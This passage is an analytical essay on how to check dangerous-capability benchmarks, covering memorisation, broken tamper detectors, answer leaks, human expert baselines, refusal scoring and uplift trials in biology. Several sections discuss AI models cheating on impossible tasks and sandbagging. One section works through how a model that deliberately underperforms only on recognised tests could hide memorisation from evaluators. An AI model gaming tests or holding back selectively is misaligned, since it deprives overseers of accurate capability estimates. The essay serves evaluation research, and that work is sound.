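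ImpossibleBench would not detect the memorisation that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. A model that reproduces Django's original fix from memory passes the hidden test for `edit_only`, because Django's developers wrote that test for that fix. The same model would fail an ImpossibleBench task, because the original fix does not pass the altered tests. Detecting memorisation requires hidden tests that the remembered fix passes but that check for something the task never mentions, while detecting tampering requires visible tests that no honest solution can pass.

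Detectors can be faulty too. Zhong and colleagues checked that their altered SWE-bench tests rejected both the original fix and unchanged code. They discarded the alterations that failed this check, which were 8.8% of the single-answer ones and 3.4% of the contradictory ones. But a test file that doesn't run also rejects everything, so a detector broken in this way would still pass.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found this problem in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, which used the benchmark to study how training that rewards cheating affects a model. The benchmark's patch had broken the test files of 54 of the 348 single-answer SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 contradictory ones. Unlike the originals, these files failed to compile, used undefined names or lacked a file they needed. A model that tries to cheat on such a task can fail because the test file is broken, so including these tasks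 probably makes models look more honest than they are. Evaluators could catch the problem by writing one cheat for each task and checking that it passes.

### A clue in a variable name

On a nearly impossible test, a small clue can make a large difference. Each task in OpenAI's retired protein-binding test offered five candidate proteins, only one of which bound to the target. OpenAI had withheld the number of correct answers, but a variable name containing "single_true" revealed it to some interim versions of the model.

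Suppose a task lists five candidates and counts as solved only when the model names exactly the ones that bind. A solver who knows only that at least one binds has 31 possible answers and a 3% chance of guessing correctly. Knowing that exactly one binds raises that chance to 20%. OpenAI's indicative threshold was 30%, so a model with this clue could have reached two-thirds of that threshold without any knowledge of proteins.

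It did not inflate Astra's final result, which was 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the scoring rule assumed here, always naming one candidate at random would have earned about 20%, so Astra must usually have named several candidates or none. Its score may therefore reflect the withheld number as much as its grasp of protein binding.

OpenAI noticed the problem by analysing records of what the models did. A human run might not have exposed the clue, because experts working from a printed copy of the questions would not have seen the variable name. Evaluators should therefore give people the same files and software as the model, or have someone search those files for anything that gives the answer away.

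### Three kinds of proof that a task is solvable

Unsolvable tasks also turn up in tests that developers write themselves. OpenAI found that OPQA, one of its older tests of whether models can improve AI systems, contained problems that were not solvable under test conditions. Evaluators have three main ways to rule this out:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A reference solution passes | The software works, and at least one answer earns credit | Requirements that only the author knew |
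| Reviewers judge the task fair | The instructions look complete to an informed reader | Gaps that the readers overlook |
| Someone completes the task unaided | The task contains enough information for a person with that skill | If the person fails, the cause may be skill, time or effort |

A reference solution doesn't guarantee that a task is sound. Every SWE-bench task had one, because the tests came from the original repair, but OpenAI later found 82 of the tasks to be faulty. The reference solutions for Evolve-CTF's disguised hacking exercises have the same limitation. A reference solution may also work on one computer and fail on another. For its own tests, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists only the 484 of 500 tasks that were validated on its infrastructure.

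*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) sets a higher standard for repairing tasks that agents have passed illegitimately. After each repair, the researchers replay earlier attempts to confirm that the cheats now fail and that honest solutions, including the reference solution, still get full credit. Agents then try the task afresh, and the researchers count it as ready for reuse only if at least one agent passes legitimately. This rule is sensible, but a sound task may fail it just because it is too hard for the agents.

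Reviewers can spot missing information without solving the task, which makes a review much cheaper than a human run. But a requirement can look obvious to a reviewer who has just read the test or the official fix, even if the description omits it. To avoid this, reviewers could read only the description and list what a solution must do, and their lists could then be compared with the tests. Any tested behaviour missing from every list would need a closer look.

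### Human runs on long software tasks

The largest set of human completions comes from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities by the length of the tasks that models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totalling 2,529 hours. The participants averaged about five years of relevant experience.

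| Tasks | Human attempts | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, from one minute to 30 hours | 558 | 286 | 51% |
| Short single steps, up to 30 seconds | 249 | 236 | 95% |

METR had human runs for 148 of its 169 tasks and estimated how long a person would take on the other 21. Those estimates are closer to a reviewer's judgement than to proof that anyone can do the tasks.

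Nearly half the attempts at the longer tasks failed, so one failure is poor evidence that a task is impossible. If half of all qualified people can solve a task, a group of five will all fail about 3% of the time. If a fifth can solve it, all five will fail a third of the time, and it takes 14 people to bring the chance that everyone fails below 5%. A single success proves that a task is solvable, as long as the person had no AI help and did not already know the answer.

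Who solves the task also matters. In a smaller experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers. A maintainer may succeed by using knowledge that the task does not supply, and that success would then be weak evidence that an outsider, or a model, could solve the task from its description.

METR has continued to revise its tasks, announcing in January 2026 that it had removed 15 of the original 170, changed the definitions of 40 and added 73 new ones (METR, 2026). Some of these changes may have been unrelated to solvability, but a benchmark evidently still needs maintenance after extensive human runs.

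OpenAI could feasibly have had engineers attempt every task in SWE-bench Verified. The 2024 reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Even if those 45 took four hours each, one attempt at every task would take about 490 hours, a fifth of the time spent in METR's study. Engineers new to the projects would need longer, but OpenAI could have started with the 138 tasks that o3 often failed.

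Longer tasks are harder to check with human attempts. The longest task in METR's 2025 study takes a person about 30 hours, so five attempts would take nearly four working weeks in total. Evaluators might reserve these attempts for tasks that models pass unexpectedly or that reviewers disagree about.

Models can also now solve some problems that no available expert can, so a task that every tester fails is not necessarily unsolvable. This matters for OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, where the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%. OpenAI could publish how many experts solved each question, then show a second group of specialists the official answers to the questions that nobody solved. If the specialists can trace an answer back to details in the question, the question was probably just hard. If they can't, and a model still gives that answer, evaluators should look for a leak before they credit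 the model with exceptional skill.

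## Choosing the people and making the two runs comparable

Specialists can fail a solvable task because they lack the skill, time or tools. Evaluators therefore have to choose suitable people and test them under conditions that allow a fair comparison with the model.

### Who should take the test

The right people depend on what the evaluators want to know:

| Question | Whom to test | What to look for |
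|---|---|---|
| Can the task be solved? | The best specialists available | At least one honest success |
| Does it need expertise? | Novices and experts under the same conditions | A large gap between their average scores |
| Does the wording give answers away? | Good test-takers with no training in the subject | Scores above chance |
| How does a model compare with the profession? | A representative sample of working experts | The whole range of scores |

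To show that a bicycle question can be solved, evaluators should pick the best mechanics they can find and give them all afternoon. But those mechanics' scores would be a poor basis for a threshold, because a model could score below them and still outperform most mechanics.

Comparing novices with experts shows how much a score depends on training, but only if both groups try equally hard. If evaluators pay experts well and recruit novices cheaply online, part of the gap in scores will come from a difference in effort.

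People who know nothing about the subject are the best choice for detecting shortcuts. An expert who picks the longest option may also know that it is right, but someone who has never touched a bicycle and still scores 45% on questions about bicycles must be using the wording, common sense or luck. Evaluators should pay these people for each right answer, because a bored participant who clicks at random will score at chance even if the questions are full of clues.

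*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends a small pilot with any of these groups. A pilot can reveal that people misunderstand the instructions or find the task more tiring than expected.

### What an expert score of 22% shows

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) shows how hard an expert score can be to interpret. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, written and reviewed by virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short post about the test, the 36 experts who took it had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-areas. They averaged 22.1%, while Astra scored 55.8%.

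Matching questions to each expert's speciality is fairer to the experts, but it means that they took different tests. Evaluators should therefore compare a model with each expert using the model's score on that expert's questions. By this measure, OpenAI's o3 beat 34 of the 36 experts (94%).

Strict scoring explains part of the low average, since one mistake among a question's four to ten statements loses all the credit. If a solver judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of getting all *n* right is *q* to the power *n*. Working backwards from the two scores gives the accuracy on individual statements:

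| Statements per question | Experts (22.1% of questions) | Astra (55.8% of questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 86% |
| 6 | 78% | 91% |
| 10 | 86% | 94% |

With six statements per question, experts who score 22% could be judging nearly four in five statements correctly, so the scoring rule makes them look much less competent than they are. It doesn't create Astra's lead, though, because Astra would still make fewer than half as many errors as the experts.

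The scoring rule can also change comparisons between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes an early variant of VCT that asked for one correct statement per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. Under the all-or-nothing rule, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Comparing a model's 59% on the easier format with the experts' 22.1% on the harder one would greatly exaggerate the model's lead.

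Narrow specialities could also explain part of the low average. Even within a sub-area, a virologist may know one group of viruses or one technique well and have little experience with others. Evaluators could check this by asking people how recently they had done the kind of work in each question. If people scored much higher on work they did every week, the low average would be due more to how virologists divide up their field than to the questions.

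Faulty questions can't explain the whole result unless Astra's score is inflated. Astra answered about 180 questions correctly (55.8%). If those were all sound and the other 142 were all faulty, the experts would still have solved only about 40% of the sound questions, and most of their failures on those would need another explanation.

The experts' individual answers would help identify faulty questions. If several experts independently choose the same set of statements and it differs from the official answer, the official answer may be wrong. If their answers vary widely, the question is more likely to be hard or ambiguous.

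### When experts use unfamiliar methods

*ABC-Bench* has a very different baseline because its three tasks require biologists to write code. They design DNA fragments that will join into a longer sequence, disguise a sequence from the screening that DNA suppliers use, and program a laboratory robot. The experts had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent experience, at least a year of molecular biology and at least two years of Python. They had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. Evaluators prohibited AI help and checked for it by reviewing screenshots and comparing submissions with models' answers.

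| Task | Experts | Experts' average | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 12 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Screening evasion | 13 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Laboratory robot | 9 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The averages hide the fact that more than half the experts scored zero or close to it on both fragment design and screening evasion. The study also gives each model's percentile among the experts, and the individual scores on fragment design can be worked out from these. One expert got full marks, four scored about 0.75 and seven scored zero. These scores reproduce the published average and its standard error. Similar reasoning shows that seven of the 13 experts on screening evasion averaged no more than about 0.04.

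The study's headline finding is that every model it tested outperformed the median expert. But the median score on fragment design was zero, so any score above zero was enough to beat it. The five experts who did well are better evidence about the task, because they show that people can solve most of it within the limits, though something stopped the other seven almost completely.

That obstacle may have had little to do with biology. The researchers fixed simple syntax errors before scoring, but some experts also made deeper mistakes in their code. Biologists would normally design fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand. The researchers suspect that the emphasis on coding held the experts back, and recommend letting people use their usual tools in future.

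The experts may also have had too little time. They spent 175 hours in total, an average of 4.9 hours across 36 attempts (including two incomplete ones that the researchers excluded), which is very close to the limit. Many experts probably ran out of time, unless the total counts the time allowed instead of the time used. The researchers also thought that feedback after an early task would have helped people spend less time on background research and more on checking their work.

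### Performance and competence

Psychologists comparing minds have long distinguished competence from performance, and failing because of an unfamiliar tool illustrates the difference. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Holding a toy takes hand control that babies lack, so how long they stare is better evidence of what they know.

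Removing a constraint can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it much harder to attribute chimpanzees' trouble with language to the shape of their throats.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

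- Give the machine human limits. An image model might receive pictures through a filter that imitates the human eye.
- Give people the machine's limits. Image classifiers confidently label certain meaningless patterns as, for example, a crossword puzzle, which seems absurd. But a classifier has to choose a label from a fixed list. When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.
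- Give each the version of the task that suits it. In one experiment, people's ability to recognise part of an image collapsed once the part became slightly too small, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the parts to suit people. With parts chosen to suit networks, the networks showed the same sudden collapse.

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) likewise warns that researchers can misread results when they treat human behaviour as the reference point. In a solvability check, researchers could reword a question until it seems natural to virologists, then blame the model for a drop in score caused by formatting.

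How evaluators should handle obstacles depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether a task can be solved, they should remove every obstacle they can. To calculate an excess drop, they should make the obstacles equal on the original and altered versions, for both people and models. To estimate real danger, they should keep the obstacles that an attacker would face. A biologist who fails because she can't write Python may know biology very well, but if the attack needs code, a model that can write it still helps her.

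### Matching the conditions

A mismatch in the conditions can bias both the baseline and the excess drop:

| Condition | Common mismatch | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Time | People have a tight limit and the model has a large token budget | People score too low, and lose further ground if the altered version takes longer to read |
| Tools | The model has software that suits it and people lack their own | The model's lead partly reflects the tools |
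| Internet | One side can look up a published answer | Scores on the original rise, which exaggerates the drop on a fresh version |
| Pay | People earn the same whatever they score | They may give up on versions that look strange |
| Practice | The model sees solved examples and people don't | People lose points while learning the format |
| Scoring | The model gets its best of several attempts and people get one | The model's ability looks too high |

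In HumanVQA, which varied how long people saw each image, 13 of the 20 models did better than people who had only an 80-millisecond glimpse, but only six did better than people who read the question first and took their time. Kang and colleagues also found that people's accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower when they chose from the original two to five answer options than when every question was reduced to two.

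On V*, a benchmark that depends on small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%. The best human score that Kang and colleagues obtained was 60.6%, even though participants chose between only two options. Participants couldn't zoom in, so tiny objects may have been impossible to see on a fixed-size display. Using the lower score as a human baseline would mean comparing models with people who may not have been able to see the relevant details.

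Poor conditions for the human participants can also make a model look less suspicious. Suppose a model's score falls from 80% to 65% on reworded questions, while people with plenty of time would fall from 50% to 48%. The model's excess drop is 13 percentage points. If a tight time limit makes people fall to 40% instead because the new wording is longer, the excess drop is only 5 points, and evaluators may overlook memorisation.

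Undisclosed AI use is a particular problem because the experts' baseline then partly measures the model they consulted, and they may pick up the same leaked answers. A ban needs some enforcement, such as the screenshots that *ABC-Bench* used. Researchers also need to check effort. Kang and colleagues put eight attention checks in their online study and accepted people who failed at most two. Cowley and colleagues suggest including easy questions with clear answers to identify people who aren't trying, and asking participants how they approached the task.

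### How much a small group can establish

OpenAI sets some thresholds at the 80th percentile of experts, meaning the score that 80% of experts fall below. It has to estimate that score from small groups, such as the 12 people who took TroubleshootingBench.

If evaluators choose 12 experts at random to find the true 80th percentile score, each expert has an 80% chance of scoring below it. The chance that all 12 score below it is about 7% (0.8^12), and the chance that no more than one reaches it is 27%.

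With 12 experts, a natural estimate of the 80th percentile is the third-best score. That score could plausibly lie anywhere from the 52nd to the 95th percentile of the whole population of experts, so a threshold meant to represent a very good expert might represent an average or an outstanding one. With 36 experts, as in VCT, the range for the eighth-best score narrows to between the 64th and 90th percentiles. Estimating the 80th percentile to within five percentile points would take about 250 experts. These figures assume random selection, and a group recruited from one laboratory could be unrepresentative however large it was.

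Luck in individual scores can also raise a threshold set at a high percentile. Suppose every virologist had the same 22.1% chance of answering any VCT question correctly, and each answered 20 questions. More than a quarter would still score 30% or higher, and the 80th percentile would be 30%. OpenAI derived its VCT threshold of 31% from the 78th-percentile score of 30.8%. If the experts answered only about 20 questions each, that threshold could reflect luck more than superior skill. Giving each expert more questions would reduce this effect, but adding more experts who each took a short test would not.

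Lucky experts also make it harder for a model to reach the top of the ranking. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-5.5 outperformed all but one expert on World Class Biology, a set of 96 questions about very rare knowledge. That expert had answered only two questions. Someone with a 40% chance on each would get both right 16% of the time, so the expert's score is very weak evidence of superior ability. SecureBio still placed the model at the 100th percentile, which seems reasonable, although setting a minimum number of questions in advance would be cleaner than making an exception afterwards.

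### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A model's score can also misrepresent its competence because it declines to answer. OpenAI's tacit knowledge test has 60 questions, each with four choices, about things that people usually learn through hands-on work or from others in the field. Astra's result depends heavily on how evaluators count its refusals, which include answers that it left incomplete for safety reasons:

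| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 38 of 60 | 63.3% |
| Left out | 38 of 44 | 86.4% |
| Correct | 54 of 60 | 90.0% |

OpenAI reports the first and last of these. The middle figure assumes that none of the 16 refused questions earned credit. The threshold is 80%, or 48 correct answers, so Astra would have needed to answer ten of the 16 correctly. It was right on 86% of the questions it answered, so it would probably have reached the threshold unless the questions it refused were much harder.

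The threshold is more demanding than it sounds because it is based on the experts' most common answer to each question, and a group's vote is usually more accurate than its individual members. If five experts were each right 68% of the time, independently of one another, their majority answer would be right 81% of the time. A model that scores just below 80% could therefore be well ahead of a typical expert.

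SecureBio leaves refusals out of many of its scores. This works well when a model rarely refuses, but can mislead when it refuses often. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on a test about especially dangerous pathogens, but Claude had refused more than 90% of the questions, so its score reflects only the small share it answered.

A model can also refuse a request and still help with the task. In one protein-design task, SecureBio recorded a refusal in every GPT-5.5 run, but the model still earned points because, after declining, it researched an "alternative" workflow that met many of the original criteria. Giving every refusal either zero or full marks would have misstated how much the model helped.

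Refusals affect an excess drop even more if they become more common on the reworded questions. Suppose a model scores 80% on the original questions without refusing any. On the reworded ones, it gets 60% right and 20% wrong, and refuses the other 20%. People's scores fall from 50% to 45%.

| Treatment of refusals | Model on reworded questions | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | 15 points |
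| Left out | 75% | 0 points |
| Correct | 80% | −5 points |

Counting refusals as correct is cautious when OpenAI compares a score with a threshold, but in this calculation it could hide a leak. Evaluators should report all three versions and treat the result as unclear if the versions lead to different conclusions.

A better solution is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse. These versions can perform differently from the ordinary model. On one of OpenAI's new protein tests, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model scored 0.35, although the helpful-only model did slightly better on another test. Evaluators should therefore use the same version of the model for the original and altered tasks.

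Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct because nothing marks the affected answers. Astra's score on WMDP fell by 16 points when OpenAI instructed it to do badly. Suppose a model has memorised a public test and would score 85% on the original and 65% on an altered version, while people score 60% and 58%. The model's drop is 18 points larger than people's. If the model recognises the public test and holds back 16 points only there, this excess drop shrinks to 2 points, which hides most of the evidence of memorisation. A model that has not memorised the test can look as if it has if it holds back only on the altered version. Holding back by the same number of points on both versions leaves the excess drop unchanged.

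If a model misses many questions that people's scores show to be easy but answers the hardest ones, it may be hiding its ability. This pattern is only a reason to investigate, because models and people often find different things difficult. A model could also avoid the pattern by choosing its mistakes carefully.

### What developers disclose

These problems are difficult to spot from outside unless developers describe how they tested people. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria. For a human baseline, it asks developers to report:

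- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the model's
- how long they had, what resources they could use, what motivated them and how long they spent on a typical question.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who lack time, tools or incentives can produce a baseline that is too low, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. They draw on a 2025 paper about human baselines by Wei and colleagues, who recommend calculating the necessary sample size in advance. Wei's team also notes that evaluators sometimes save money by giving people a shorter test, which makes the human scores harder to compare with a model's.

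Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three of the more detailed model reports from spring 2025, those for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria they summarised were partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. None of the reports gave an example question or specified what results would have overturned its conclusions about the model's capabilities.

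The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed's team added published expert scores, which made the results much easier to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. One comparison, on VCT, was unequal because the experts had taken the all-or-nothing version and Gemini had taken the easier one.

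Outside biology, human baselines are often missing. Kang and colleagues reviewed the papers behind 101 image-question benchmarks and found that 49 reported one. Of those, 28 didn't give the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit. Kang's team notes that the human tests may have been careful even where the papers don't describe them.

OpenAI's description of its four written biology tests for Astra is better than most of these but incomplete. OpenAI gives the number of experts and some information about their background for three of the tests, but only the consensus score for the tacit knowledge test. It doesn't report how long the experts had on any of the four tests or how much it paid them.

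STREAM's criteria cover only how developers report a test, so meeting them doesn't guarantee that the test is sound. A company could get full credit for openly describing a baseline of three tired postgraduates, though readers would then know to give it little weight.

### When a model beats every expert

Finding people who can match the model is becoming harder. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model outscored every human expert on all four of its knowledge benchmarks, as earlier OpenAI models had.

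Even if a model beats everyone in a random sample of 36 people, up to 8% of the profession could plausibly still do better than it. With a sample of 12, up to 22% could. It may be worth finding those few specialists for a solvability check.

A group of ordinary experts can also solve more questions than their average score suggests. If five people attempt each VCT question and each has an independent 22% chance of solving it, at least one will succeed 71% of the time. Some of those successes will be lucky guesses. With four statements per question, five people guessing at random would produce at least one right answer 28% of the time. Evaluators should therefore ask for an explanation before they count a success.

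The excess drop is less useful when the model and the experts start with very different scores. Suppose rewording VCT makes it harder, and both Astra and the experts lose half their scores. Astra would fall from 55.8% to 27.9% and the experts from 22.1% to about 11%. The excess drop would be about 17 points, even though both had lost the same proportion. Marking each statement separately would help, because the experts would start higher and have more room to fall. Evaluators could also compare the experts with an older model of similar ability, but a result for that model wouldn't show how the stronger one reached its answers.

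Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so experts can judge work they couldn't have done. In SecureBio's tests, Astra gave the first response to earn full credit on both criteria of a task about evading DNA screening. OpenAI reports that SecureBio's experts then identified possible problems with the response's efficiency and reliability, which left its practical value uncertain.

Experts also know things that have never been published. When SecureBio's scientists gave a version of GPT-5.5 a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. The scientists could recognise the match only because they knew about the study. This is good evidence that the model wasn't reproducing a published paper, though one case can't show how often it would succeed.

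McCaslin and colleagues accept that a developer may leave out a human baseline when models already score far above experts. That is sensible if the baseline is only meant to rank the model against people, but less sensible if it is meant to check the test, because a model's high score doesn't rule out clues in the wording or errors in the answer key. People with no biology training can still look for the clues, and specialists can still check the key. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that comparing models only with each other can obscure how capable they have all become.

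For practical tasks, evaluators can sometimes judge success by the physical result. *ABC-Bench* describes three experiments in which o4-mini-high wrote programs for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA from a commercial kit. A human assistant loaded the programs and passed error messages back to the model until they ran. The researchers confirmed by sequencing that all three experiments produced the intended DNA, so they could tell that the programs worked without needing an expert who could write better ones.

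## What trials of people working with AI add

A working robot program is good evidence that the model can write such programs. But an attacker would also need to know what to ask for, notice when an answer is wrong and do the rest of the work. An uplift trial measures whether people achieve more with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use.

For bicycle repair, researchers might recruit 100 people who have never fixed a bicycle and randomly assign half to use the internet and an AI model and half to use only the internet. Everyone would get a bicycle with the same fault, the same tools and an afternoon to fix it, and a mechanic would inspect the results without knowing who had used AI. Random assignment is needed because people who choose to use AI may also be keener or more practical than those who don't. Blind scoring prevents the mechanic's opinion of AI from affecting the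 scores. Participants would still know which group they were in, though, and those without AI may try less hard as a result.

The control group, which works without AI, is itself a human solvability check. Suppose the task is to repair a bicycle. If 40% of the control group succeeds, the task is possible with ordinary tools and a model has room to help. If nobody succeeds, the bicycle may be beyond repair, and if nearly everyone does, even an excellent model can't raise the success rate much. Comparing the control group with the group that has AI tests whether a model that scores well on a benchmark is useful to a person, which altered tasks can't show.

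In early trials that RAND and OpenAI published in 2024, people worked on written tasks about biological attacks with or without AI models from 2023. Neither trial found a statistically significant benefit from using the models. Models have since improved so much that these results are mainly of historical interest.

### Biology questions with and without AI

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio. The trial used two groups of novices and eight sets of biology tasks, all done at a computer.

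Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions from six of the sets over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI on a fixed schedule. Because each person did both, differences in general ability largely cancel out. But the sample is small, and what people learned from a model on one question could have helped them on later questions they answered without AI, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

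The other 47 people had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. They attempted the longer tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without AI.

Participants with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Claude Opus 4. Participants without AI could search the internet with AI summaries switched off. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task.

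| Task set | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One coding task from *ABC-Bench* | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On VCT they even did slightly better than the experts, who averaged 22%.

The study's summary describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.5 times. At 5%, the odds of a right answer are 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, whereas multiplying the accuracy itself by 4.16 would give 21%. Converted in the same way, the interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.3 times. The benefit is still large, but comparisons with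 other trials should use the smaller figure of 3.5.

The 5.1% on VCT also serves as a solvability check. Novices without AI scored about as well as random guessing, even with a search engine and up to 90 minutes for each question. Evidently, the wording doesn't give the answers away to people without training, and they can't easily look them up. However, the number of answers was small. If each of the 60 questions went once to each condition, novices got about three right without AI and 17 with it.

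### What gets lost between the model and the person

Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

Part of the reason is that participants didn't know which model was best and spread their questions over several. Most also tried to check what the models told them, and about half said they were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A novice who can't judge a virology answer may replace a right answer with a wrong one when trying to check it.

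AI brought no benefit on the long virology task. Everyone who attempted it received the key scientific paper and had two hours to study it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the main advantage AI gave elsewhere, which was finding the relevant information. That is plausible, but only 15 people attempted the task, and the researchers had accidentally left a required section out of the instructions.

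### Leaks can reach people too

A few participants found questions from LAB-Bench and from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of specialist knowledge, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting answers to the exam early. They continued with LAB-Bench, where participants could find few of the questions online, and asked them not to look at the answers. Most people answering written questions were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good scores, so they had little reason to cheat.

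This kind of leak can distort an uplift trial in either direction. If people without AI find the answers, the model's contribution looks too small. If the model finds the answers or has memorized them, its contribution looks too large, because the novice only has to copy its output. An uplift trial that uses benchmark questions therefore shares the benchmark's weaknesses.

Humanity's Last Exam was also the clearest case of novices with AI outscoring the models alone, with 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that people and models can work well together on open-ended questions. But the trial used only 18 questions from the exam, so the gap is little more than one question, and answers found online could explain it.

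Memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of the overall benefit, because only LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam had public answers. Scores still rose fourfold on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, whose answers were not public. However, the models could have answered unpublished questions by using shortcuts in their wording, then given those answers to the novices.

### Novices in a laboratory

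*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They had a goal for each task and an equipped laboratory, but no instructions, and had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

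An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups first took a four-hour course on using AI models. Two couriers collected the samples under code numbers and mixed the groups together, so the people who measured the results didn't know whose samples they were. In exit surveys, four people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

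The researchers chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including VCT and ProtocolQA, so the trial is a fairly direct test of whether such scores predict usefulness in the lab. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome.

| Task | Success rate with AI divided by rate without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
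| Growing cells (core) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two ways without adjusting for the number of tests, so one significant result could easily be luck.

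### Too few people finished

The main result is inconclusive because very few people in either group completed the core tasks (a floor effect). When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete them without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 people. Instead, five people finished without AI and four with it. With so few finishers, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit. Even if ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The researchers calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

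An earlier pilot had the opposite problem. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for improvement. Both problems would show up in the control group's results, so researchers could pilot a task with people who have no AI to learn whether it is hard enough to need help and easy enough that some people finish it. Such a pilot would have to be large. Active Site's pilot tests suggested that its tasks would be easier than they turned out to be.

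Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes anything from a moderate reduction in success to a substantial increase. They put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. The analysis is reasonable, but they chose it after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

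They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, from starting the task to final success. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except final success in assembling DNA. These 21 leads are not independent evidence, because everyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through. Some early steps also require little skill. For example, people with AI submitted their first requests for DNA-assembly materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

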